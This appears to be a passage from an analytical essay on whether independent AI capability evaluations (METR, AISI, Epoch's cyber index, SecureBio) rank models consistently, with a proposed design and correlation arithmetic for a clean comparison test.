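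METR and AISI are the most useful pair for comparing the rate of progress. AISI's cyber tests and Epoch's cyber index are the best candidates for comparing the order of models. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 for the cyber index.

Some of the 34 may still overlap with AISI's tests. The cyber index includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that has no score on the general index and was available only to selected testers, including AISI. If Epoch's inputs include AISI's results, the agreement between AISI and Epoch that Mythos Preview is at least as good as GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Epoch publishes the processed results behind the cyber index, so anyone can check whether they include AISI's.

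The cyber index can't confirm AISI's doubling time, because Epoch scales its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. The subject indexes can still show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* analyzed about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. AISI also found the model well above trend.

METR's software tasks and SecureBio's virology questions have even less in common, but they test different abilities, so if they rank two models differently, both rankings may be right. Naam compares estimates from METR's chart with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. Those horizons are also largely separate from METR's data, but they can't rank the two companies' models.

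### What a clean test would need

A clean test of whether independent measurements rank models in the same order would use models chosen in advance and released within about six months of each other. At least two organizations would score the same versions at the same reasoning settings and treat refusals the same way. Each would write its own private tasks, time its own people on them and use its own software. None would see another's results before submitting its own, so they couldn't check results that disagreed more carefully than results that agreed.

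The test would need at least 12 models. With 12, Kendall's τ between two unrelated rankings is within about 0.43 of zero 95% of the time, so a higher value would be clear evidence of agreement. With six, τ could exceed 0.7 by chance.

A third series would make it possible to estimate how far two linked series share errors. Suppose that series A and B have some link, that C has none with either, and that all three measure the same ability with errors of the same size. C has only true ability in common with A and B. If it correlates with each of them at 0.75, then 75% of the variation in scores comes from ability and 25% from error. If A and B correlate with each other at 0.85, the extra 0.10 must come from errors they share, so

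r = (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.4

By the formula for the effective number, A and B would then count as about 1.4 independent series instead of two. The calculation overstates r if C tests a somewhat different skill, because that also lowers C's correlations with A and B. SecureBio's virology test would therefore be a poor choice of C if A and B are both software series.

Readers can check some of this without new testing. Epoch's code is public, so anyone can remove METR's results from the index, recalculate it and compare the two rankings again. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can refit its time horizons without the very short tasks and see whether the 2024 acceleration remains.
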